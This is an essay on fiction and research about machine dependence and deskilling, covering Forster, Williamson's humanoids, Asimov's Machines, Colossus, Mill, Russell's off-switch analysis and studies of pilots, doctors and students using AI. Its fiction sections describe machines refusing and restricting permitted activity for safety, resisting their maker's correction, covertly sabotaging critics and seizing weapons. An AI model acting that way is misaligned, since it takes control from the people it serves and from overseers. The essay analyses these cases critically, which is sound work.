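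In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, people keep their skills but lose the chance to use them. Engineers have recorded a master machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes without him. He is comfortable but no longer needed, like most of his neighbours, who can join either the army or a public works corps. The novel ends with an uprising in which a crowd wrecks the town's machinery. Almost at once, men in the crowd are happily repairing a machine that sells orange drink. They missed being useful, and they know how to mend machines, so they start rebuilding the system that replaced them.

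Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" describes a more complete recovery of a lost skill. In a future where everyone leaves arithmetic to computers, a low-ranking technician studies how old machines worked and teaches himself to multiply on paper. The method had survived inside the machines, where anyone could have found it, much as the full directions survive in Forster's story. The generals are delighted, because a man who can calculate costs less than a computer and they can put him in a missile. The technician has no say in how they use his discovery, and he kills himself.

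The Pixar film *WALL-E* is the most hopeful of these works. Seven centuries after people left a ruined Earth, their descendants ride around a spaceship in floating chairs and can barely stand. The autopilot refuses to take them home because the head of the company that built the ship ordered it long ago never to return. The captain struggles to his feet and switches it off, and the passengers land and learn to farm with the help of robots. They regain control of the ship immediately, but need longer to regain their strength and skills, and they never have to give up machines. Their recovery looks easy in the film because the autopilot has a working off switch and the Earth can grow food again.

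### Claims that evidence could test

Most recent praise for Forster concerns his gadgets. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, traces how readers have taken the story as a comment on screen culture, virtual reality, gated communities and the limits of globalisation, and then as "lockdown fiction". Engelsberg Ideas quotes Vint Cerf, a computer scientist who helped design the internet, as saying that it sounds like everybody on Zoom. Mitrulescu notes a surge of scholarship from 2020 onwards. Forster predicted video calls well, but the comparison with lockdown is weaker. Governments ordered people to stay apart in 2020, and many longed to meet, whereas Vashti thinks it bad manners to shake even her son's hand. Forster's claims about causes deserve more attention than his gadgets, and at least three of them could be checked.

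Forster claims that dividing knowledge among specialists eventually leaves a system that nobody can repair. An anonymous reader in an online discussion, *the machine stops by e m forster 1909*, objects that people have always lamented the loss of technical skills and no catastrophe has come of it. The reader observes that few computer science graduates could physically build the components of a PC. This is a fair point against the simple version of the claim, because specialists who can talk to one another may repair a thing that none of them understands alone. The stronger version concerns faults that cross the boundary between specialisms. If Forster is right, such faults should take longer to repair in an organisation where nobody has worked on both sides.

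Forster also claims that people stop resenting defects that nobody fixes. Suppose the lift in an office building sticks twice a week. The tenants make forty complaints in the first month and three in the twelfth, though the lift is no better. They may have stopped minding, as Vashti stopped minding the flaw in her symphony, or they may have learned that complaining is useless. Somebody would have to ask them whether the lift still annoys them to find out which. In either case, a manager who counts complaints will wrongly conclude that the lift has improved.

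Forster's claim about dependence on a single system is the easiest to put into numbers. If air, light, food and beds each fail on one day in a hundred, independently of one another, all four will fail together on one day in a hundred million, or about once in 270,000 years. Now imagine that they fail only when a power station they share is down, which happens one day in a hundred. Each service fails as often as before, so someone who tracked only her own light would not notice the change, but all four now fail together three or four times a year.

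A shared system may still be the better choice if it is easier to maintain. But even if the station failed only one day in ten thousand, everyone would lose everything at once about every 27 years. Real power cuts and software failures can show how people cope when that happens. In the story, one device still works after the Machine stops. The door of Vashti's room turns on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station, and it opens when she presses the button.

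## How could obedient machines come to restrict the people they serve?

Obedient machines could come to restrict people if their makers also order them to keep people safe, and safety outranks obedience. Jack Williamson imagined this in "With Folded Hands", a story that *Astounding Science Fiction* published in July 1947 and that Moskowitz later reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*. Unlike Forster's Machine, its machines never break down. They are small black robots called humanoids, and a single brain on a distant planet controls them all. Their maker gave them one rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

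The main character, Underhill, sells androids, which are big, clumsy household robots, in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a glittering new showroom on a lot that had been vacant, where the salesmen are humanoids.

### A free trial

The humanoids offer every household a free trial. In return for permanent service, they ask people to sign over all their property and call this a legal formality. Underhill refuses to sign, but his wife Aurora accepts the trial while he is at work. When he orders the humanoid out of the house, it says it can't leave unless Aurora asks it to. She doesn't, because it has just done her hair and is cooking the most elaborate dinner of Underhill's life.

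Underhill's refusal to sign makes little difference. One of his salesmen gets a humanoid and quits because it tells him he no longer has to work. The humanoids' company makes a large deposit at the bank, which then declines to lend Underhill any more money. Soon humanoids are working at the bank, and they petition for his bankruptcy. The judges and lawyers have humanoid assistants, so the case takes only a few days, and a bulldozer knocks down his shop.

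Stoddard's *Perfect Servants* (2006) reads this takeover as a picture of socialism, because the humanoids end up with the economic role that socialists had planned for the state. That reading fits the role they end up with better than the way they get it, since they arrive as a company with brochures, ask for no down payment, and ruin their rivals by giving the product away. In Butler's argument, a manufacturer has to buy machines because his competitors have them, but Underhill is competing against the machines themselves.

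The humanoids start restricting people after they have begun to serve them. When Underhill runs a stop light, a humanoid explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The new doors in his house have no knobs, and he can't work the bath taps, in case somebody drowns himself. Aurora likes to cook, but the humanoids won't let her because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. She also loses her needles, her car, her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations, and finally her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Her ten-year-old son may not have wooden building blocks, which are hard and might splinter, so the humanoids make him soft plastic ones.

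Aurora eventually asks, in tears, whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids. The one beside her husband replies that its function is to serve all men forever. She could have sent it away in the first week. She still knows how to sew, and the family could manage perfectly well alone if the humanoids gave back the doorknobs, but she has lost authority over her own house.

### Safety before everything

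The slogan lists service and obedience before protection, but the humanoids act as though protection came first.

Suppose a woman wants to swim in a lake where she has a one-in-a-million chance of drowning. The swim is worth 1 to her, and her death counts as a harm of 100,000 on the same scale. A guardian who weighs risks against benefits multiplies the chance by the harm and gets an expected harm of 0.1. The guardian lets her swim because this is less than the benefit of 1.

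A machine guardian that puts safety before everything compares options by their risk and considers their value only to break a tie. It would keep a swimmer on the shore because she is safer there, however much the swim was worth to her.

| Activity | Chance of death | Expected harm | Value to her | If the guardian weighs | If safety comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swim | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 | Allowed | Forbidden |
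| A journey to her daughter's wedding | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A short cut over thin ice | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two guardians agree about the ice. Somebody who tested them only on obvious dangers would think they followed the same rule.

If the second guardian could ignore tiny risks, say anything below one in 100,000, it would let her swim only if it considered each swim separately. If she swims every day for fifty years, that is about 18,000 swims, and her chance of drowning comes to nearly 2 per cent. A guardian that considered her whole life would stop her again. The guardian that weighs danger against pleasure would still let her swim, because the pleasure adds up as fast as the danger does.

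Two options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so under the strict rule the tie-breaker is rarely used. The philosopher John Rawls described this general problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that when principles are strictly ranked, the higher ones must make definite demands that people can meet, or the lower ones will never apply. A robot can fully obey a rule against hitting anyone and then move on to its other duties, but it can never finish guarding people from harm, because there is always some smaller risk left to remove.

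A person's order is one of these lower considerations. The humanoids will cook, clean and fetch on command, since none of this endangers anyone. But they refuse any order that adds risk, and most of what people want to do for themselves adds a little. People can therefore choose only among things the humanoids have already approved. Aberystwyth University's account of the story says the humanoids take their mission literally, but they do this with only one clause, the one about preventing harm, and let it override the others. If they had taken "obey" literally, they would have left the house when Underhill told them to.

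Their treatment of unhappiness follows from the same ranking. They count misery as a harm, which is a reason to let Aurora keep her hobbies, but they could end her misery either by giving back her needles or by changing her. The needles might prick her, whereas humanoid surgeons are very good. On planets the humanoids have run for longer, many people have needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy. The Directive doesn't define "harm". If the humanoids counted the loss of a person's memories and purposes as an injury, these operations would be among the worst things they do.

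### Why their maker cannot recall them

Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have built the humanoids. His physics research had led to a war that killed almost everything on his planet, and afterwards he wanted machines that no politician or general could misuse. He therefore designed the central brain to protect the Directive from human tampering. He also exempted himself, so that no humanoid could touch him or enter a room where he was unless he asked.

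Sledge finds out what he has done when a man comes to kill him. The humanoids seize the attacker and operate on him, and Sledge next sees him in bed with a silly grin, saying how much he likes the humanoids. Sledge tours the planet and finds people idle, watched and hopeless. When he goes back to rewrite the Directive, the humanoids ignore his exemption, keep him away from the controls and put him on a ship. Decades later, in Two Rivers, he and Underhill secretly build a weapon to destroy the brain, but it fails. The humanoids had known about the weapon and let him finish it because they wanted it as a power source. One of them explains that his freedom is "subordinate to the Prime Directive".

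Sledge ranked protection first and locked the Directive against change. The lock was the more obvious mistake, but the ranking alone might have been enough to stop him from correcting the machines. If he had relaxed the Directive, people would have gone back to driving and climbing, and some of them would have died. A machine that puts protection first therefore has a reason to stop anyone, including Sledge, from relaxing the Directive. To keep control, he would have had to rank his power to correct the machines above protection. His exemption gave him a similar power, but it ranked below protection.

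The humanoids still follow Sledge's exemption when it doesn't threaten the Directive. Once the weapon is disabled, Sledge collapses, and a humanoid stands over him without moving because it may neither help nor hinder him. He gives up his exemption to get treatment. The humanoids save his life and remove his memory of having invented them, then tell Underhill that they have cured him of a brain tumour and some hallucinations. Terrified, Underhill says that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation.

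His announcement is worthless as evidence, and so is everyone else's, because people who complain have surgery and only favourable reports are left. The same doubt applies to Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids*, which began as a magazine serial in 1948 and, as Tangent Online records, became a book in 1949. Kirkus Reviews finds it more hopeful than the first story. Stoddard thinks the ending can be read as favourable to the humanoids, but he leaves open whether Williamson meant this seriously or as grim irony, like the end of Orwell's *1984*.

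### Machines that never give an order

Isaac Asimov had already given his fictional robots three laws in a strict order. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders, unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself, unless this conflicts with either of the others. Stoddard points out that Williamson's slogan rests on the same assumptions, and he argues in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* that Williamson was looking at Asimov's robots from a different angle. (John W. Campbell, the author of "Twilight", edited the magazine in which both men published, and helped to formulate the laws.)

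On a strict reading, Asimov's robots should have confiscated the needles too, since the First Law forbids them to let people come to harm through inaction. Asimov recognized this problem in "Little Lost Robot", also from 1947, in which robots keep rushing to rescue men from radiation exposures too brief to hurt them, until the managers order some robots built without that clause.

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, describes a subtler kind of guardianship. Enormous computers called the Machines plan the economy of each of the world's four regions. Small things have begun to go wrong, such as a canal falling two months behind schedule and a food plant laying people off. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who oppose the Machines, is disobeying their instructions to discredit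 them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells him that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Each error reduces the influence of a member of the Society. The Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and they protect themselves because humanity needs them.

These Machines forbid nothing. An executive can ignore their advice, but Calvin explains that his tendency to disobey becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machines allow for it, so his refusal no longer changes the outcome. The humanoids take away far more freedom, but their victims know they have lost it.

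Byerley is horrified that people have lost any say in their future. In Shmoop's summary, Calvin replies that they never had any, because they were always subject to the weather, economic forces and war. She welcomes the Machines, which can finally make such conflicts avoidable.

Calvin's reply overlooks that the Machines, unlike bad weather, single out the people who complain about them. Voters can study an economy and demand a different policy, but they can't do this with the Machines, which conceal what they are doing to spare people's feelings. Calvin also can't check whether the Machines are right about what humanity needs. In a scene that LitCharts recounts, she agrees that people no longer understand their own creations. She trusts the Machines because they follow the First Law, but the humanoids follow nearly the same law.

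### Open command

The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) rules by force. An American president gives it control of the nation's nuclear defence and boasts that "no human being can touch Colossus", a line Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book came out. The computer links with its Soviet counterpart, takes charge of the world's nuclear weapons and announces that it now governs. When its designer, Charles Forbin, and his colleagues try to sabotage it, it has the saboteurs executed and destroys Los Angeles.

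Forbin's team, like Sledge, made the mistake of putting their machine beyond anyone's reach, and then needed to reach it. But Colossus has to threaten people because they don't want what it offers, and everyone can see who is in charge. Its control also has gaps. According to EBSCO, Forbin claims that humans need regular sex, which the computer can't understand, and a fellow scientist's visits then give him a link to the resistance. The humanoids, by contrast, keep sex "carefully supervised".

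Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to respect and love it. He answers "Never!", though the book closes on a doubtful "Never?". The humanoids don't wait for affection, because they can produce it by surgery. The survivors under Colossus can still say that they hate it, though this is hardly a reason to prefer Colossus, which kills everyone in a whole city.

### Are the guardians wrong?

Sledge had serious reasons for wanting guardians. Wars had ruined his planet, and he designed the humanoids to end war, crime and poverty. Anyone who would rather have freedom should admit how much of all three it might bring. People also accept milder restrictions for their own protection, such as seat-belt laws. The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), argues that people misjudge their own interests so predictably that governments should sometimes stop them, for example by banning cigarettes.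 But Conly requires that a ban do more good than harm, so her argument would let the woman swim.

John Stuart Mill took the opposite side in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force on an adult to prevent harm to others, but never merely for his own good. By this test the humanoid was right to stop Underhill from driving through cross traffic at the lights, but wrong to take Aurora's needles, novels and sweets. Mill exempted children, so taking her son's building blocks needs a separate argument. Laboratories are a harder case. The humanoids close them because the work there can produce dangers, and Sledge's own research did destroy a world, so Mill's principle would allow at least some control.

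Mill also discussed a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the man doesn't know about the danger and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. The humanoids would take that decision away from him by removing the bridge.

One of Mill's reasons against interfering with a person is that he knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can, so outsiders will probably interfere in the wrong place. Better machines weaken this reason. A system that had recorded everything Aurora ate, read and complained about for ten years might predict better than she could what would please her.

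Another of Mill's reasons doesn't depend on the guardian's ignorance. He thought that people develop judgement and character only by making choices, as muscles develop only through use. He imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and held that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. A guardian that makes someone's choices for her deprives her of that practice, however clever it is. Whether judgement really decays without practice is partly a question of fact.

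Mill denied that anyone can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. The humanoids' contract comes close to this because nobody can cancel it. Mill's objection would apply even if most people in Two Rivers signed willingly, as defenders of the humanoids could argue. Sledge consents while he is struggling to breathe.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

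Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames this kind of disaster on giving a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. It would then take an order to stop as evidence that it has probably misjudged what someone wants.

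Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and their reasoning applies to Aurora's needles. Suppose a humanoid of Russell's kind thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would gain 10 units from losing the needles, and a 30 per cent chance that she would lose 20, because she loves sewing. If it just takes them, the expected gain is 7 − 6 = 1. If it asks her first, she agrees in the first case and refuses in the second, so the expected gain rises to 7, and it therefore asks. More generally, if *u* is what an action is worth to her, asking is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than E[*u*], the value of going ahead, or 0, the value of doing nothing.

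This would fix much of the problem. The humanoid would leave when Aurora told it to, and it would treat Sledge's wish to rewrite the Directive as a sign that something was wrong with it.

But the calculation assumes that Aurora answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, asking is worth 7 − 13*p*, which still beats acting alone unless she is wrong almost half the time. If the machine has watched her for years and is 99 per cent sure that she would be better off without the needles, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*p*. It then does slightly better by not asking if she is wrong even one time in fifty. A confident machine that thinks people unreliable will therefore behave much like a humanoid, which justifies itself to Underhill by telling him that human beings can't tell good from evil. If the machine is right about Aurora, perhaps it should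 act, as Conly might say, but it could be just as confident and wrong.

Russell's proposal also needs a rule about which preferences count. After his operation, Sledge thinks the humanoids are wonderful, so a machine that aimed to satisfy whatever preferences people ended up with could reach its goal by surgery. Russell acknowledges that machines might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Preferences also conflict, as when Aurora wants the humanoid to stay and her husband wants it gone. Real systems that restrict people, such as by blocking a payment, usually carry out an organisation's policy, so somebody would have to decide whether such a system should learn the organisation's preferences or the customer's. Russell also raises the danger that people may freely ask for so much help that they can no longer run their own affairs.

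Making the humanoids uncertain about people's preferences might not have helped the Underhills' daughter, Gay, who is eleven and wants to be a great musician. The humanoids never forbid her to play the violin. They teach her, and she improves, but she gives it up because she sees that she will never be as good as they are. A machine that understood what she wanted might have left the lessons to a human violin teacher, if it could still find one.

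## Do people lose their skills when machines do the work?

People keep some skills for years after a machine takes over the work, and lose others quickly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the losses matter even when the machine does the job well. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a chemical plant, the operator watches the automatic controls and takes over when they fail. Bainbridge argued that both tasks are harder than they look.

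Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the machine may take over as a beginner. He may overshoot a new setting, correct and overshoot again, where a practised operator would reach it smoothly with a few small movements. He also takes over when something is already wrong, and cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy corrections. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

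Watching a machine is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Some managers make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, so the plants were, she wrote, "riding on their skills". Her most worrying point is that their successors would never have those skills, because people learn how a plant behaves mostly by controlling it and seeing what happens.

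Automation can make a plant safer overall even when its operator loses skill. Suppose the operator of a hand-run plant faces 50 awkward situations a year and mishandles one in a hundred, which causes an accident every two years. After automation, he has to step in only once every five years, but he is so rusty that he mishandles one case in five. The plant then has an accident every 25 years. It is more than twelve times safer, even though he is twenty times more likely to mishandle each situation. His rustiness would matter much more if the machine failed often, or if a single accident could kill hundreds of people.

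Bainbridge argued mainly from other people's research on operators and attention, and did not measure lost skill herself. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisited her argument with case studies from three fields that rely on complex technology. Researchers can test for lost skill more directly in aviation, by switching off a pilot's automation in a simulator and seeing what the pilot can still do.

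### What airline pilots forget

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers tested hand-flying (reading the instruments and moving the controls) separately from the thinking that goes with it, such as knowing where the aircraft is and what to do next.

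The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Yet when they approached the airport without either aid, they kept to 47 of 48 assigned courses. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

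The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the computer that normally tracks the route. They had all learned to do this in training, but none had practised it recently.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
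| Staying above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Taking the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks the computer usually does for them. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a serious error.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and then introduced faults. When an altimeter went wrong, every pilot remarked on it, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. The hardest fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until they set off the stall warning, which warns that the wings are about to lose their lift. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, while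 the rest set it off between 4 and 13 times before they dealt with the problem.

Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suspect that pilots can keep their navigation skills by following the flight closely while the computer navigates. But carelessness might instead cause both the daydreaming and the navigation errors.

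The bigger weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so some may never have navigated well by beacon. Casner and colleagues rely here on an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their thinking skills declined significantly. Together, the two experiments support what Bainbridge said about thinking skills. She seems to have been too pessimistic about manual skill, at least in people who once learned it thoroughly.

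### Air France 447

A similar airspeed fault occurred on a real flight on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, which left two co-pilots to fly by hand at night while the captain was resting. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

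In the NASA simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning. The Air France pilot mostly kept pulling up, although at one point the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, noted in its 2012 final report on Air France Flight 447 that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed readings there. This suggests that they had never learned these skills, rather than lost them. Automation still contributed, because an autopilot normally flies the aircraft at cruising height, so pilots have few chances to learn on the job.

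The investigators also found that the warning was confusing. It cut out when the measured speed was very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The accident had so many causes that nobody can use it to estimate how much skill pilots lose through automation.

The accident does show why a poor performance without the machine is hard to interpret. A pilot who could once navigate by beacon and now cannot has lost a skill. The Air France co-pilots apparently never acquired the one they needed. A person may also have a skill but not bother to use it because he is used to getting help. The remedies differ, since an airline can give refresher courses to pilots who have forgotten a skill but has to teach it from the beginning to those who never learned it. Research on AI help has found some evidence of all three problems.

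### Doctors after three months of AI

The best-known study of experienced professionals is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Towards the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They didn't use it for every patient, so the study could compare examinations without AI in the three months before it arrived (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients).

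Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall. The true fall could therefore be small or large, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The doctors already knew how to find adenomas, so if they caused the fall, they must have lost some ability or stopped looking as hard. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

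With AI switched on, doctors at the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the rate before AI arrived. Yet in earlier trials, doctors found more adenomas when they used this kind of AI. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much in three months that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would also account for part of the fall in the detection rate without AI.

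The doctors may also have looked less carefully because they had got used to the machine pointing things out. Budzyń and colleagues allow for this. They write of a possible effect on "endoscopist behaviour" and don't claim that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. Nobody checked whether the doctors' performance would recover after a few months without AI.

However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a "reassuring signal" because doctors who used AI appeared to have learned from it. The findings are mixed, so it is too early to conclude that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy.

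### People who are still learning

Students and trainees have less skill to lose, but if they use AI to do the work, they may never learn to do it themselves.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but then did 17 per cent worse in an exam that everyone took unaided. These are relative changes, so if the students without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50.

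Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better in practice than their classmates and showed no detectable deficit in the exam. Fan says this suggests, but does not prove, that the design can reduce the harm, since a small deficit could have escaped detection. The result also shows that practice scores are a poor measure of learning, because despite their large lead in practice, the students with hints did only about as well as their classmates in the exam.

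Adults who learn at work face the same problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a tool for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and could read instructions and search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

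The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 per cent of the marks, though the paper gives it as 17 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That makes sense, because the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user had run into only one. Finding errors is also the skill people most need to check code that AI has written.

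The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was well within chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. Four people asked it for all the code and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged only 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent. Two had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the keenest learners may have asked better questions.

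In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Sean Goedecke objects to people treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". The AI users were not slower, and they lost no ability, since none of them knew Trio beforehand. They learned less about one tool in about an hour, on a task unrelated to their jobs, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could. A programmer who expected to use Trio for the next year might have tried harder to understand it.

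This affects experienced people as well as beginners, because they too have to learn when they pick up a new tool. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early trial run, 35 per cent of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record people's screens.

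### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked whether people also try less hard once the help is gone. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

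| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 people from the group working alone but only 6 from the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could still get answers from the AI. As a result, the group working alone ended up with stronger members. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everybody before introducing the AI and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solved problems shrank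 from 17 points to 6. Chance would not easily explain the remaining gap, but it could easily explain the difference in skipping.

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. In each experiment, the AI users' extra skipping equals about half of the gap in solved problems. Giving up could therefore explain at most about half of their poorer results, even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest comes from problems they tried and got wrong.

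Practice probably explains much of that. The people working alone had just done a dozen similar problems by themselves, while many of the AI users had done few or none, so the AI users could have fallen behind without losing any ability. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they did worst on the final problems, solving 65 per cent. People who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as those who had worked alone. Here again people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though they had started with similar scores.

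Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. This would explain the skipping, but annoyance would also explain it. People who have just lost a useful tool for no apparent reason, with no money at stake, might skip a sum they would happily do the next morning. The AI sessions lasted only minutes and the test followed at once, so the experiments can't distinguish a bad mood from a lasting change in character. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

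### How much can a small study show?

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a small but widely discussed study, Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT and her colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of the 18 people who had written without help.

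Eighteen people in each group are plenty to detect a difference that large. If ChatGPT had no effect on people's ability to quote, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 30,000 attempts. But the finding is not very surprising, since people remember little of a text that somebody else wrote, and it doesn't show that their memory had become worse.

The more alarming claim is that using ChatGPT leaves a "cognitive debt" that shows when people later write without it. The evidence comes mainly from a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. Nine had used ChatGPT before and now wrote without it, and the other nine made the opposite switch. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between them is about one standard deviation either way. Liu and colleagues' first experiment found a difference in solved problems of about half that size, which a study with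 groups of nine could easily have missed or found reversed.

The brain recordings don't establish whether people lost skills either. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions as they wrote, but that could be because ChatGPT was doing some of the work, just as a cyclist's legs work less hard on an electric bike. To find out whether their skills had declined, someone would have to take ChatGPT away and test them over several weeks, alongside similar people who had never used it.

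### Studies that found no harm, and how long the harm lasts

Some trials have found no loss. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people took supervised tests. When tested without the AI assistant, those who had studied with it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and they kept most of this gain a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had used it to produce text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

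In another trial of 117 people, Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved students' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), people practised responding to others with empathy themselves, and an AI only commented on their attempts. They improved by almost a full standard deviation.

Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, the longest delay among the trials in Fan's review. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. This is better evidence of a lasting difference than any same-day test, but the chatbot users probably never properly learned the material, which is different from losing a skill they once had.

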